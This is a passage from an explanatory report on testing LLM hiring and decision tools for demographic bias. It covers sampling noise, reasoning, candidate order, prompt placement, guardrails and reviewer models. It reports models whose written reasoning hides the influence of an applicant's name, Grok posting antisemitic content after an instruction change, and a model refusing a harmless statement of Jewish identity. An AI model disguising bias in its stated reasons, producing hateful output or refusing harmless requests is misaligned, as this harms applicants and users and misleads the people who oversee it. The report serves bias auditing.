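where f = 2p(1 − p) is how often two runs of the same CV would differ. For the stronger CV at temperature 1, chance accounts for 39.2 points of the flip rate, and the 7.9-point gap adds only 0.6. A flip rate that looks like noise is therefore weak evidence that a tool is fair. The demographic gap is a more sensitive measure because random flips in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

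Researchers can remove some of the noise by giving both versions the same seed, a number that fixes the software's random choices. In the ideal case, Emily and Fatima would then receive different decisions only when the random draw fell between their two probabilities. On the stronger CV, their decisions would differ 7.9 per cent of the time instead of 39.8 per cent.

Young and Matthews (2026) used this method at a temperature of 0.7 in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* None of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study, which covered 17 models, was significant after correction. Estimates were less precise for opioid decisions than for pain ratings, so the result does not rule out a gap in prescribing. Not every service supports seeds. Google's service for Claude Haiku 4.5 did not accept one, and setting one had no effect on Beam, a newer open-weight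 model.

#### Why temperature 0 is not fully repeatable

Even at temperature 0, the model's scores can vary slightly from run to run. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the provider is processing at the time. When "interview" and "reject" have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can reverse the decision.

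Bellibatlu and colleagues ran four models on their own computer at temperature 0. Three made the same decisions every time, and the fourth varied in 2.7 per cent of comparisons. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, ran on a commercial service and still varied in 2.3 per cent of comparisons at temperature 0, down from about 10 per cent at temperature 1. A provider can remove this source of variation with specially designed software, but the model then runs more slowly.

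### How many runs does a test need?

The answer depends on whether the firm wants to know about one CV or about its whole tool. For one CV, the number of runs of each version is roughly

runs = 7.84 × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

The 7.84 is the square of the 2.8 used for the detection floor. For the stronger CV at temperature 1, the firm would need about 500 runs under each name to have a good chance of detecting the 7.9-point gap.

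To measure the average gap for the whole tool, the firm can run each version once if it uses enough CVs. With 1,000 CVs like the stronger one, the standard error would be about 2 points and the detection floor about 5.5 points. With a fixed number of requests, the firm should usually test more CVs rather than repeat runs. Running 200 CVs five times takes as many requests as running 1,000 once, but gives a less precise estimate if the effect of a name varies between CVs.

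The firm still needs some repeats to find out how many of its flips are noise, and the number needed varies by tool. In the clinical test, majority voting over five runs reduced variation only from 8.7 to 5.3 per cent, so close decisions were still unstable. Testing too few cases can also mislead, as with an earlier estimate of 13.6 per cent based on four patients. The logistics firm could start by running 100 varied CVs ten times each, then add CVs until the estimate settles.

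### What a test at temperature 0 can miss

Gao and colleagues ran their hiring audit at temperature 0, as did Vohra and Ravikiran where providers allowed it. A product may run at a higher temperature. The default for older Claude models is 1, according to *Request and Response*, a technical reference from Amazon Web Services.

Setting the temperature to 0 can hide variation in a model's answers. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) had models simulate people with mental health problems and checked whether their depression scores reached a treatment threshold. At the default setting, between 20 and 80 per cent of scores reached the threshold in 15 of 48 combinations of model and patient group. At temperature 0, all the scores within each of those 15 combinations fell on the same side of the threshold.

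The same problem can conceal the effect of a safeguard. Suppose an anti-bias instruction halves the influence of the name, so that the stronger CV's scores change from 1.2 and 0.8 to 1.1 and 0.9. At temperature 1, the gap falls from 7.9 to 3.9 points. At temperature 0, the gap is zero with or without the instruction, so the instruction seems to do nothing. The borderline CV's gap at temperature 0 stays at 100 points, even though the instruction has also halved the difference between its scores.

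At temperature 0, an instruction can also seem to increase bias when it only makes the model stricter. Suppose it lowers both of the stronger CV's scores by 1.1, to 0.1 and −0.3. The name affects the score exactly as much as before, but the gap jumps from zero to 100 points at temperature 0, while at temperature 1 it grows only from 7.9 to 9.9.

No paired decision audit from 2026 appears to have varied both temperature and an anti-bias instruction in the same experiment. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) included an instruction to ignore race, housing and other non-clinical details in every prompt, and used a deterministic setting throughout. Rabbi and colleagues tested both temperature and fairness prompts, but in separate experiments.

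The closest evidence comes from *When to Invoke* (2026), which tested a safeguard for rating toxic language on GPT-3.5 and Llama at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. On most datasets, ratings differed least across groups at temperature 0. This may not hold for choosing between applicants, which is a different task, or for newer models, since GPT-3.5 is several generations old.

The logistics firm could test this on its own tool by running the same CVs with and without the instruction, at temperature 0 and at the setting it plans to use, which would give four sets of results instead of two.

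### What to do when the provider fixes the setting

Kimi, which offers the Kimi K2.6 model, does not let customers change the temperature, and neither do OpenAI and Anthropic for some newer models. Kimi also fixes top-p at 0.95. When the model answers yes or no to whether a candidate should get an interview, this setting reduces a 4 per cent chance of a yes to zero but leaves a 6 per cent chance unchanged.

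Anthropic's own service rejects a changed temperature on recent Opus models, but OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers, ignores it, which is harder to notice. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the company will ignore temperature and top-p for Claude Sonnet 5, and OpenRouter does the same for Claude Opus 4.7. A firm could therefore request a temperature of 0, receive ordinary random samples and report the results as deterministic.

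In other models, the firm can set the temperature only by giving up another feature, such as reasoning. A table that users compiled on OpenAI's forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists GPT-5.2 as accepting temperature and top-p when reasoning is off. If the firm compared that configuration with the same model's reasoning mode, it would be changing both the reasoning and the sampling settings, and could not tell which had altered the gap.

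If the provider fixes the setting, the firm should test at that setting and use enough CVs to average out the noise. It can use majority voting to make decisions more consistent, although five runs cost five times as much as one. Voting can also widen a gap, so before adopting it, the firm should run its paired test on the final votes as well as on the individual answers.

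## Do written reasoning, answer format and the placement of text matter?

Written reasoning, answer format and the placement of text can all change a demographic gap, but none reliably reduces it. In a comparison of more than 41,000 pairs, switching on reasoning raised the flip rate about fivefold. Models that barely distinguish men from women when scoring CVs one at a time favour women more clearly when they have to choose between two. Information about a user's background has had a stronger effect in the system prompt than in the user's message, although the wording also differed between the two.

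Deployers often make these choices for reasons unrelated to fairness. The logistics firm might turn on reasoning to get better answers, or ask for a ranking because its recruiters want a shortlist. Either change could alter the gap without anyone at the firm having considered that it might.

### Why reasoning could reduce bias or disguise it

If a model writes out the job-related facts before giving its verdict, those facts could carry more weight, because the model bases the verdict partly on the reasoning it has already written. The applicant's name should then determine the verdict in fewer cases.

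But the name is still in the input while the model writes its reasons, so it can influence which facts the model picks and how it describes them. The model might describe six years in one job as loyalty on Emily's CV and as a lack of ambition on Fatima's. The decision would follow from the reasons, and a recruiter would see nothing wrong with either. Karvonen and Marks found reasoning like this, which never mentioned race or sex even though the decisions varied with both.

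*Thought Branches* (2025) offers a way to trace such hidden effects. It groups similar sentences from many reasoning texts and estimates how much each type changes the answer:

effect = average of [ p(yes, after the sentence) − p(yes, before it) ]

It then compares how often each type appears for different candidates. Suppose a remark about "too little recent experience" lowers the chance of an interview by 20 percentage points, and appears in 30 per cent of the reasoning texts for Fatima and 20 per cent of those for Emily. That remark would account for about 2 points of the gap in their chances of an interview, even though it doesn't mention ethnicity.

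### What happened when researchers switched reasoning on

In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models of about 32 billion parameters with and without reasoning. They turned reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning block, so the model went straight to its answer. They converted 5,000 records from each of three public data sets into short profiles and made a second version of each with the person's sex or race changed. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend within two years, or would default on a credit card.

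The last two columns count new flips, which are pairs that received the same answer without reasoning but different answers with it. The two sides are White and non-White people in the reoffending task, and men and women in the other tasks.

| Task and model | Flip rate, reasoning off | Flip rate, reasoning on | New flips, "yes" only for man or White person | New flips, "yes" only for woman or non-White person |
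|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, Qwen3 | 2.1% | 7.9% | 186 | 176 |
| Income, QwQ | 3.2% | 9.0% | 231 | 212 |
| Income, R1-Distill | 2.0% | 13.3% | 337 | 309 |
| Reoffending, Qwen3 | 2.9% | 6.9% | 170 | 174 |
| Reoffending, QwQ | 0.3% | 7.0% | 82 | 269 |
| Reoffending, R1-Distill | 0.3% | 12.5% | 63 | 116 |
| Default, Qwen3 | 0.5% | 2.1% | 61 | 44 |
| Default, QwQ | 2.5% | 12.0% | 232 | 363 |
| Default, R1-Distill | 0.2% | 9.7% | 276 | 207 |

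The flip rate rose in all nine combinations. Reasoning removed 620 of the original 688 flips but created 3,508 new ones.

An increase like this can occur without any bias, because almost all the pairs already agreed. Suppose 980 of 1,000 pairs agree, and reasoning reverses 5 per cent of all answers at random. About 93 of the 980 pairs would then disagree, while only about two of the other 20 would come to agree. Pan and colleagues derive the same result and use it to explain why new flips outnumber those that disappear.

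They also point out that the flips cannot come from random sampling, because the models always chose the most likely token. But changing one word in a profile can change the course of a long reasoning text, whether or not the word concerns race or sex. The main experiment cannot show how often this happens, because it has no pairs of profiles that differ only in an irrelevant word.

The direction of the new flips is better evidence of bias. In the income task, they split almost evenly. In the reoffending task, QwQ's new flips went against non-White people by 269 to 82, a split that chance would almost never produce, and added 3.7 percentage points to the gap. R1-Distill's new flips added the same amount, while Qwen3's were almost balanced. In the default task, QwQ's new flips went mostly against women and R1-Distill's mostly against men. Across the nine combinations, reasoning widened the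 overall gap in four, narrowed it in four and left one essentially unchanged.

Reasoning also made the models more certain. In the newly split pairs, the two sides' probabilities of "yes" differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points without reasoning and 83.5 with it. When Pan and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at ten places and forced an answer, one side typically kept its original answer while the other drifted to the opposite one. If the logistics firm sent only uncertain verdicts to a recruiter, it would miss most of these cases. But the model is certain only given the reasoning it has already written, and a second run with different reasoning could end in the opposite verdict.

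These were mid-sized models judging very short profiles, so larger models given full CVs may behave differently. The pattern also appeared in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B when a prompt asked them to reason. In Vohra and Ravikiran's exploratory test of two newer models, reasoning reduced a small rating advantage for Black applicants. When Tan and colleagues required a rationale for each verdict on a CV, about as many models improved as got worse.

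Studies also disagree on whether reasoning reduces stereotyping. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, found that reasoning reduced bias in word associations for some models. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found no significant reduction across ten models. They also found that models with stronger associations made more discriminatory choices in medical tasks. In an evaluation of 36,000 clinical vignettes, Sorich (2026) found that the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 frequently perpetuated racial and gender stereotypes about common conditions.

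### Did step-by-step prompts remove bias in radiology?

Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues report a more encouraging result in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026). They took 286 diagnostic puzzles from the journal *Radiology* and wrote eight versions of each patient's history, describing the patient as an Asian, Black, Hispanic or White man or woman. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the history with either the images or a written description of them.

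Horiuchi and colleagues compared three prompts. The first asked for the most probable diagnosis, the second also told the model to repeat the process ten times and reconcile the results, and the third added a request to think step by step. Across 123,552 answers, the basic prompt produced ten statistically significant differences in accuracy by race or sex, the repetition prompt produced four, and the step-by-step prompt produced none. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and they concluded that step-by-step prompting may help reduce bias.

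The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The researchers ran 288 tests, 96 for each prompt, and did not correct for multiple testing. Fourteen tests were significant at the 5 per cent level, about as many as would be expected by chance alone.

The split of ten, four and none looks less like chance, but the ten results are not independent. Gemini diagnosed Hispanic women correctly 28.9 per cent of the time when it used the images and the basic prompt. Three of the ten differences are between that high score and the scores for White women, Black women and Hispanic men. A high score for Black men in Gemini's text-only results accounts for two more.

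Counting only significant results also leaves out gaps that just miss the threshold. With the basic prompt and the images, GPT-5 was 2.6 percentage points less accurate for Black women than for White women, which was barely significant. With the step-by-step prompt and no images, Gemini was 2.8 points less accurate for White women than for White men, but this larger gap was not significant and so counts as no difference. The researchers directly compared the prompts' overall accuracy but not the size of the gaps.

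### A reasoning test that was really an instruction

Shi and colleagues also credit reasoning with reducing bias in their video-game characters. In what they call the chain-of-thought condition, the average fairness score rose from 77.9 to 83.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 85.9 to 88.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 100 means identical treatment.

But the text they added is a list of principles, not a request to reason. It states that all traits are equally common and that decisions "should not be influenced by" class, race, age or nationality. The original prompt for setting discounts already asked for a brief analysis. The experiment therefore tested an anti-bias instruction, and the results were as uneven as those of other instructions. Scores improved on 19 of the 24 combinations of model and task and fell on five. For example, DeepSeek began dividing action points identically by age,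 but its score for offering equal discounts by age dropped from 82.1 to 71.6.

### Scoring one candidate or choosing between two

A model that scores CVs one at a time can give two applicants the same mark, but if it has to choose between them, even a slight preference may decide the outcome.

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested both formats on 22 models. Each model read a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and chose the better candidate. It then chose again between the same CVs with the names swapped. The test covered 70 professions and produced 30,690 valid decisions.

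The 22 models chose the woman 56.9 per cent of the time, and this preference was significant in all of them. They chose the candidate listed first 63.5 per cent of the time, and that preference was significant in 21 models. Reasoning models showed no less gender bias than the others.

Swapping the names makes it possible to separate the two preferences, because each sex comes first equally often. If w₁ is how often the model picks the woman when she is listed first, and w₂ how often it picks her when she is second, then

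gender preference = (w₁ + w₂) / 2 − 50

position preference = (w₁ − w₂) / 2

If the two preferences add together, Rozado's averages imply that the models choose the woman about 70.4 per cent of the time when she is listed first (w₁) and about 43.4 per cent when she is listed second (w₂). The gender preference is 6.9 points and the position preference 13.5. A researcher who always listed the woman first would therefore greatly overestimate the preference for women, while one who always listed her second would conclude that the models preferred men.

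The gender difference was much smaller when the models scored the same CVs separately from 1 to 10, with women averaging only 0.09 standard deviations higher. If a model always picked the candidate it would have scored higher, women would get roughly 54 per cent of the choices, assuming normally distributed differences. Direct comparison therefore seems to enlarge a small existing preference.

Rozado reports that the scoring difference was not significant for any individual model. This is hard to reconcile with the pooled result unless the individual tests used averaged data, because the pooled t statistic of 16.1 corresponds to about 3.4 in a typical model, well above the usual significance threshold of about 2.

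Small changes to how the CVs identified candidates also affected the models' choices. Adding a line that stated each candidate's sex raised women's share to 58.9 per cent. Adding pronouns beside one candidate's name made the models more likely to choose that candidate, for both men and women, and candidates with pronouns received 53 per cent of the choices overall.

Replacing the names with "Candidate A" for men and "Candidate B" for women reversed the result, giving men 52.3 per cent. The models slightly preferred the letter A, and the gap disappeared when Rozado alternated the letters between the sexes. A firm that replaces names with labels should therefore assign the labels at random.

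Language models wrote all the CVs and job descriptions, and the candidates in each pair were closely matched. The tested models, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, are also old. The preference for women may be smaller in newer models or when one candidate is clearly better.

Other formats can reverse the direction of a gap. Lukk cites a study by Nghiem and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred women when choosing among job candidates, but suggested lower salaries for women than for equally qualified men when considering candidates one at a time. An employer that used the same model for both tasks could favour women when selecting candidates and underpay them when setting salaries.

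#### What a firm can do about order

If the logistics firm's software sorts applicants by surname, Clark will always come before Khan. A model with no ethnic preference, but with the average preference for the first-listed candidate in Rozado's test, would then choose Emily Clark over Fatima Khan 63.5 per cent of the time. Alphabetical order could therefore turn a preference for position into an ethnic gap where surnames differ between ethnic groups.

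Randomising the order stops the advantage from going systematically to one group, but each applicant's chances still depend partly on luck. The firm can instead run every comparison in both orders and treat conflicting answers as a tie. It should also let the model declare a tie. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in their rankings because a model forced to rank identical applications must choose arbitrarily, and position may be the only consistent influence on its choice.

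The firm can find out what determines the model's choice between two CVs by making four requests, which cover both ways of assigning the two names and both orders of the CVs. If the model picks the same CV all four times, its choice depended on the qualifications. If it picks the same name every time, the choice depended on the name, and if it picks the same position, it depended on the order. Mixed answers mean that more than one of these mattered or that the choice was unstable.

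### Does it matter where the text goes?

Neumann and colleagues tested whether information about a user has a different effect in the system prompt than in the user's message. They used 50 identities, such as Christian, socialist and union leader, with six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each kind of user, the models described each of the 50 groups in 200 words, and a separate classifier scored how negative each description was.

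For each group described, the researchers subtracted the lowest negativity score from the highest across all 50 kinds of user, then averaged the results. A score of zero would mean that a model described each group, such as centrists, equally negatively to every kind of user. Five of the six models scored higher with the identity in the system prompt. The increase ranged from 0.06 for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B to 0.34 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while GPT-4o mini showed almost no difference.

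When the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists often "lack the courage and conviction to take a firm stand". When users said in their own messages that they were nationalists, the model described centrists' views neutrally.

The models also ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants and disaster relief. The researchers compared each ranking with the one the model gave when it knew nothing about the user, using Kendall's τ:

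τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked four transplant patients A, B, C, D when the user's message said that the user was Black, and A, C, B, D when the system prompt did. The two rankings order five of the six pairs of patients the same way, so τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. On average, stating the identity in the system prompt moved rankings further from the original than stating it in the user's message, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When habits and preferences only implied the identity, putting them in the user's message had the larger effect in the bigger models.

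The experiment changed the wording along with the position, so it cannot separate their effects. The user's message only stated the identity, as in "I am a socialist". The system prompt described the user and also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction might make a description of centrists more hostile even in the user's message. A cleaner test would use the same sentence in both places.

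The results also concern the person asking, not the people being judged, so they are more relevant to a line in the firm's system prompt about its recruiters than to the details on an applicant's CV. The firm could test CV placement directly by sending the same pairs of CVs once in the system prompt and once in the user's message, with the wording unchanged.

### Why nobody sees the whole prompt

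If the logistics firm buys its tool from a software vendor, the vendor's template adds further text to the prompt that the firm may not be able to see. Neumann and colleagues point out that asking the model to reveal this text is unreliable because some system prompts forbid the model to disclose it. In one system prompt suggested to Azure OpenAI Service customers, for example, Microsoft tells the model to treat its rules as "confidential and permanent".

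Some effects appear only when layers are combined. Suppose the vendor tells the model in its template to favour applicants who would fit the existing team, and the firm adds in its prompt that most of its drivers are men who have worked there for 20 years. The vendor could find no gap when it tests the template without the firm's description, as could the firm when it tests its description in a different tool. Together, the two texts could still lead the model to favour older men.

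Hidden prompt text also makes before-and-after tests unreliable. If the vendor changes its template the same week the firm adds an anti-bias instruction, the firm may credit the instruction with a change that the vendor caused. Alternating requests with and without the instruction over the same period avoids this, because a template change then affects both sets of requests.

A change in instructions led Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, to praise Adolf Hitler, post antisemitic remarks and call itself "MechaHitler" on 8 July 2025 (KOST 103.5, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). xAI apologised and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

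xAI attributed Grok's behavior to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to the company statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update restored "a set of deprecated instructions" that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts, and was live for 16 hours. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that an outdated instruction in the system prompt led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones.

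This is xAI's own explanation, and the incident was not a controlled comparison. Running the same model on the same posts with and without the old instructions would show how much they contributed. If the explanation is right, a general instruction about tone was enough to produce hostility towards Jews, and a search of the prompt for demographic terms might not have found that instruction. Even xAI, which controlled both the model and the instructions, needed an investigation to identify the cause.

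The logistics firm has less access than xAI did. It can save the full text of every request its own software sends, so it can at least rule out changes on its side. It can also rerun a fixed set of CV pairs every week, even when it has changed nothing. If the gap moves by more than the usual noise, the firm can ask its vendor and provider what they changed.

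## What can guardrails and output filters catch?

Guardrails catch most slurs and openly hateful statements, though some miss hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups. They can't detect whether a model treats demographic groups differently, because they check one text at a time. To find such a gap, a deployer has to compare decisions, for example by re-running cases with a different name or tracking outcomes for each group.

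### How a guardrail handles a request

Suppose the logistics firm adds a guardrail to check the rejection letters that its model drafts. Each letter goes through four steps.

1. The firm's software sends the letter to a classifier.
2. The classifier scores the letter in several categories, such as hate, violence and sexual content.
3. The software compares each score with a threshold.
4. If a score is above the threshold, the software blocks the letter, edits it or flags it for a person to check.

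A letter that scores 0.62 for hate would fail at a threshold of 0.5 and pass at 0.7. Lowering the threshold catches more hateful letters but also stops more harmless ones. A guardrail on inputs works the same way and can block a CV before the screening model receives it.

The table shows how four providers define the category closest to discrimination. Amazon's definition comes from *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*, a guide to AWS's Bedrock service. Granite Guardian is an open model that firms can run themselves.

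| Product | Category | What the category covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | Hate | Expressing, inciting or promoting hate based on traits such as race, gender, religion, disability or caste | Score from 0 to 1 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Hate | Discriminating against, criticising, insulting, denouncing or dehumanising people because of their identity | Confidence, from none to high |
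| Microsoft Foundry | Hate and fairness | Attacks or discriminatory language aimed at a person or identity group | Severity, from safe to high |
| IBM Granite Guardian | Social bias | Prejudice based on identity or characteristics | Yes or no |

These definitions leave gaps that matter to an employer. OpenAI's list of protected traits does not include age, so an insult to older workers might count only as harassment. Microsoft rates stereotypes and prejudiced opinions as "low" severity, and its default text filter acts only on text rated "medium" or higher, according to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*. Its example of medium-severity text is a statement that old people should not be hired, especially to work with computers. A letter with the milder claim that younger applicants tend to adapt faster could pass the filter.

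The settings are also easy to confuse. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that a "high" filter strength is the strictest in Amazon's service, because it blocks even text that the classifier considers hateful with low confidence. In Microsoft's service, a "high" threshold is the loosest, because it blocks only the most severe text. Microsoft's own guide mislabels the low threshold as "least restrictive", although that setting flags the most text. A firm should therefore test its filter with a few sample sentences instead of relying on the label.

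OpenAI's service returns scores alongside the generated text but blocks nothing, so the firm's software has to act on the scores. If the check fails, the software receives an error instead of a score, and carelessly written software could treat an unchecked letter as safe. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the classifier and warns that thresholds based on its scores may need adjusting.

### Why two polite letters can both pass

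An output filter cannot detect unequal treatment from one letter alone. Suppose Emily Clark and Fatima Khan submit the same CV, and the model writes Emily an invitation to interview and Fatima a courteous rejection. Neither letter contains anything hateful. A stricter threshold would not help, because Fatima's letter would be appropriate for an applicant without a forklift licence. The filter would also need access to Emily's CV and invitation. If the tool outputs only "interview" or "reject", the filter has just one harmless word to check.

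Amazon's filter classifies the wording of a response, so it can miss a biased rejection that is politely worded, even though Amazon's definition covers responses that "discriminate". It would also let through the vague reasons for refusal in the mortgage test.

#### Equal access to career advice

The same limit applies to differences in the quality of advice. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) started from the premise that modern models rarely refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals reveals little about equal treatment. They put 30 career questions to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. Each question came from eight kinds of user, who were younger or older, male or female, and born in the US or abroad.

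Neither model refused anyone, but their tone varied. GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", with younger US-born men (a score of 0.73) than with older US-born women (0.40). Llama's advice was less positive in tone for older immigrant women than for younger immigrant men (0.55 versus 0.75 on a scale from −1 to +1).

A filter would pass all these answers, but the evidence for a real gap is weak. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues compared 28 pairs of identities on each measure and did not correct for multiple testing. Chance alone would produce five or six significant results on hedging and tone across the two models, and their tables of the largest differences show three. They call the findings exploratory.

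The hedging difference is also tiny. The paper defines the score as hedging words per 100 words, but every published average is a multiple of one thirtieth, which is what we would expect if the researchers had counted hedging words per answer. Either way, the largest differences amount to about half a hedging word in a 150-word answer.

#### The same decision, explained differently

A model can also explain the same decision differently to different people. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) tested this with 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments, each in two versions with different demographic details. Each prompt stated the decision, and the model only had to justify it. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced 400 pairs of explanations.

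The explanations in a pair differed by an average of 30 words. Veldanda reports significant disparities on all eight measures, which include length, tone and reading level. But the tests ignored the direction of each difference, so ordinary variation between two texts would count as a disparity even if demographics did not affect the model's output.

The signed differences are more informative, and most are close to zero. Explanations for women were 17.3 words longer than those for men and contained 1.25 more distinct reasons. Explanations for Muslims contained 1.55 fewer reasons than those for Christians, though this result comes from only eight scenarios. Explanations for racial minorities were 2.2 words shorter than those for White people, but the difference was not significant.

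Veldanda told the two models with the largest differences in style either to ignore personal characteristics or to give everyone equally detailed explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced differences in length or tone. Under the first instruction, Qwen3 32B's average difference in length rose from 74 to 101 words, although this increase could be due to chance.

Qwen3 sometimes gave one person an explanation of fewer than ten words and another several paragraphs. A filter that enforces a minimum length could catch the shortest explanations, but it could not detect whether a 60-word explanation was short compared with what somebody else received.

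### How well do filters catch open hostility?

Filters do much better when the problem is in the text itself. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four language models as hate-speech classifiers on 3,728 short sentences from the HateCheck collection. All four scored between 95.3 and 96.6 per cent on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful sentences caught and the share of harmless sentences passed.

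HateCheck's sentences are short and mostly explicit, so these figures are close to a best case. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested dedicated guardrail models against companies' real content rules. The models' average F1 score on hate speech under Instagram's rules was 0.715 out of 1. Across subject areas, they missed harmful text more often than they wrongly flagged harmless text.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports results for the company's own moderation model. In tests from September 2024, the model scored 0.790 for hate and 0.950 for sexual content, on a measure where 1 means that every harmful text ranks above every harmless one.

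Indirect hostility is harder to catch. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services in *Lost in Moderation*. All five missed too much hate expressed in coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. A biased business letter would more often contain hints than slurs, so the logistics firm's filter will probably miss more than the HateCheck results suggest.

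Adding more filters may help less than the firm expects, because their errors can overlap. In Wang and Song's test, all four models got the same sentence wrong 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. Part of this overlap reflects different definitions of hate, since the models included some abuse of individuals and HateCheck did not.

### Do filters treat groups differently?

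Wang and Song also ran a paired test of the filters themselves. They used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, 325 of them hateful, and filled each one with seven groups, including women, Muslims, Black people and immigrants. For each group, they calculated

excess miss rate = average of [ e − (average of e for the other six groups) ]

where e is 1 if the model misses the hateful sentence and 0 if it catches it, and the outer average covers all the hateful templates. A group that the model protects as well as the others has an excess miss rate of zero.

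Hy4 Preview missed 9.8 per cent of the hateful sentences about women (32 of 325), compared with an implied average of about 1.5 per cent for the other groups. For example, it passed "I really can't stand women like you" but caught the same sentence about every other group. The gap was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 and 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash.

The models' stated reasons suggest why. In 22 of the 30 templates that Wang and Song compared for Hy4, the model treated the sentence about women as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status for at least one other group in the same template. A model's stated reason may not be its real one.

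Giving the models HateCheck's definition of hate, which lists sex as a protected trait, did not close the gap. It also made one model miss more hate against immigrants, whom the definition does not mention. A firm that writes its own filter instructions could therefore weaken protection for any group it forgets to list.

#### False alarms about identity and dialect

Filters can also flag harmless mentions of a group. Hartmann and colleagues found that the commercial services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate, and flagged too many posts that argued against hate or used reclaimed slurs. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), two of three small language models flagged a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents. Models can refuse such text even without a filter. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama 3 8B responded to "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" with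 a refusal about discrimination.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) measured false alarms on a larger scale with sentences from the web. The table shows the share of these sentences that three guardrail models flagged.

| Guardrail | Mentions of cisgender people | Mentions of transgender people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
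| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The sentences differed in more than the identity they mentioned, because this was not a paired test. All of them had triggered at least one filter of the kind developers use to clean training data. A simple list of sexual words matched 77 per cent of the transgender sentences and 49 per cent of the cisgender ones, so differences in content could explain part of the gap.

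In a smaller sample, two student annotators would have kept 91.3 per cent of the sentences flagged by guardrails. This probably overstates the usual error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

Wang and Song's paired results support this caution. When they compared harmless sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned, most of the differences in false alarms disappeared. The remaining problem was reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

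Dialect can also affect automated judgements. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on texts in African American Language and versions in White Mainstream English. Reward models score answers during training and resemble the models a firm might use as reviewers. The models tested agreed with human preferences about 4 per cent less often on the African American Language texts, and frequently gave them lower scores.

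A filter that treats groups unequally can create a demographic gap where the screening model has none. If a guardrail flags CVs that mention an LGBT staff network and the firm's software discards them, the screening model never receives those applications. OpenAI acknowledges that its moderation model may react to demographic attributes. To reduce this, it trained the model on pairs such as an insult aimed at a real group and the same insult aimed at a black blanket. The firm can test its own guardrail with pairs of CVs that are identical except that one mentions the staff network and the other mentions a chess club.

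### A second model that reviews decisions

A reviewer model can check the CV, the job description and the first model's decision as well as the final text. It can then change the score or pass the case to a recruiter.

Dey and Jensen (2026) tested such a reviewer in their master's thesis at Aalborg University, *Integrating Agentic AI with ERP Systems for Project-Based Recruitment*. Their tool, HireX, searches a Danish recruitment firm's database for the 20 CVs closest to a job description. A language model then scores them and ranks the best ten. The test used 485 paired CVs, whose male and female versions had the same qualifications but different writing styles. It covered 21 jobs and three small OpenAI models.

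Men took 71.1 per cent of the places in the top ten without the reviewer and 70.6 per cent with it, a difference of six places out of 1,260. When GPT-4o-mini did the screening, the reviewer made 88 adjustments, but the number of men did not change.

Dey and Jensen explain that the reviewer could only reorder the candidates the search supplied. They chose the search method that most favoured men, to give the reviewer a hard test. A different search method, with no reviewer, produced a top ten that was 48.6 per cent male. But when the male and female writing styles differed more, the same method favoured women, and men's share fell to 36.2 per cent.

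The skewed search can't fully explain why the reviewer failed to correct the gap. When both members of a pair reached the top ten, the reviewer could have changed their order. The man ranked higher in 195 of 251 such cases without the reviewer and in 197 of 248 with it. This was one student project with small models and invented CVs, so a stronger reviewer might do better.

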